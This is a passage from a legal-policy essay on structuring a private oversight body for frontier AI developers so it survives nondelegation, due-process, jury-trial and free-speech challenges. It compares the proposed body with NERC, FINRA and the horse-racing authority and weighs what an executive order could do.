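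Copying the law that governs NERC would be a little riskier here, because FERC cannot rewrite a standard and, as Thomas notes, some courts have suggested that a supervisor must be able to edit the rules. On penalties, NERC's law is a better model than FINRA's, because NERC must send even settled penalties to FERC. That requirement would address the Fifth Circuit's complaint that settlements can keep a private body's conduct from reaching the agency.

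FINRA relies on its members' consent when it demands records. An AI body could not rely on consent to justify inspections, because consent means less when the law requires a company to join. FBT Gibbons reports that courts have let several people in horse racing argue that they did not knowingly and voluntarily waive their rights.

A short approval process would be safer. The supervisor could approve a program of routine inspections once a year and approve each compulsory demand for documents or testimony separately. The supervisor should also have its own power to inspect. An official on call could handle urgent requests, so that a developer would not have a week to alter or remove files.

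If a court classed the body as governmental, an engineer could refuse to answer questions that might lead to criminal charges. A private body might be able to punish the refusal itself, as FINRA can. Examiners would therefore learn less about the worst cases if the body lost its private status.

Whether a developer facing a fine could demand a jury may depend on what it did. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let a federal agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. The Court distinguished that case in *Jarkesy*, partly because workplace safety rules were new duties that did not come from traditional lawsuits. A developer would probably have a stronger claim to a jury if it were accused of lying to customers about the result of a cyber test, which looks more like fraud, than if it were accused of skipping a test required before release, which looks more like a workplace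 safety violation.

A sensible statute would therefore send serious cases of deception to federal court and let the supervisor decide fines for skipped tests and late reports. Even the supervisor's power to decide those fines may not last. Law360's *Up Next At High Court* reports that the Supreme Court scheduled a case for its November sitting on whether the Labor Department can impose civil penalties through its own judges. A broad ruling against the department could force many more fines into court, where cases often take years.

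The Fifth Circuit rejected a due-process challenge to the horse-racing authority because the law bars people with a financial interest in covered horses from the authority's board. An AI board that included executives from competing developers could not use that defense. This is a constitutional reason to keep board members from the industry out of individual cases.

The power to block a release most resembles the expulsion in *Alpine*. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a three-month block takes away half the model's time as its leading product. A court might well conclude that review after the block would come too late. The body should therefore recommend the block and send its evidence to the supervisor, which should issue the order.

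In an emergency, the supervisor could impose a temporary hold within a day or so and give the developer a hearing soon afterward. If the law requires a certificate before release, a private body's refusal to certify a model would keep it off the market as effectively as an order would, so the developer should be able to get a decision from the supervisor within days.

A developer might also claim that a block violates free speech. This claim would be stronger if the test measured whether the model expressed opinions the government disliked than if it measured whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

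The design most likely to survive a constitutional challenge is a privately incorporated body that tests, inspects and recommends, while a supervisor makes every decision that forces a developer to do something. The supervisor could also change the body's rules, take over its cases, remove its governors for cause and replace the body itself. Two of the three frontier AI bills in Congress come close to this design for testing, because private verifiers would supply evidence to a government that could block a model. The third would use government evaluators, so it largely avoids the private nondelegation problem.

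Advance review would slow an AI body less than Frazier fears, because the body would handle few cases. The horse-racing authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, far too many for the FTC to review each one in advance. Suppose an AI body made 100 compulsory demands a year and proposed ten penalties. If the supervisor spent two hours on each demand and 40 on each penalty, the work would take 600 hours, or about a third of one lawyer's year.

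A contested block would take much longer, because the supervisor's own engineers would have to check the body's tests. A supervisor that approved whatever the body recommended might satisfy a court for a while, but it would give the public little protection.

### What an executive order could do

A president could start some of this without Congress. An executive order could use the review by CAISI and the limits on federal purchases that Thomas suggests. This approach has support in *Consumers' Research*, under which an agency that keeps the power to decide "may enlist private parties to give it recommendations". The Commerce Department could also consider an industry body's findings when using its existing power over exports.

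An executive order could not create new legal duties for developers. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorized it. Without a statute, an AI body could not make a developer join, fine one that refused, demand records from a cloud provider or collect a compulsory levy. Commerce also could not transfer its export powers to the body, because an agency generally cannot pass to a private group a responsibility that Congress gave the agency. If Trump had signed the draft order that stalled in August, it would have faced these limits, and a later president could have canceled it.

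Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, calls the moment when Congress makes participation compulsory "the constitutional hinge". That is mostly right, because a voluntary body exercises little or no government power, leaving a court little to strike down. But making membership compulsory is only part of what Congress must get right. It made registration compulsory in horse racing, and the authority still lost in the Fifth Circuit.

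Starting with a voluntary body could make a later statute easier to defend. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up their planned Standards Authority under state law and choose its first board, Congress could later recognize it, as it did the horse-racing authority. A court applying *Lebron* would then have less reason to consider the Standards Authority part of the government. But Congress would inherit a board chosen by three of the companies the board is supposed to police, so the statute should require a new board with an independent majority.
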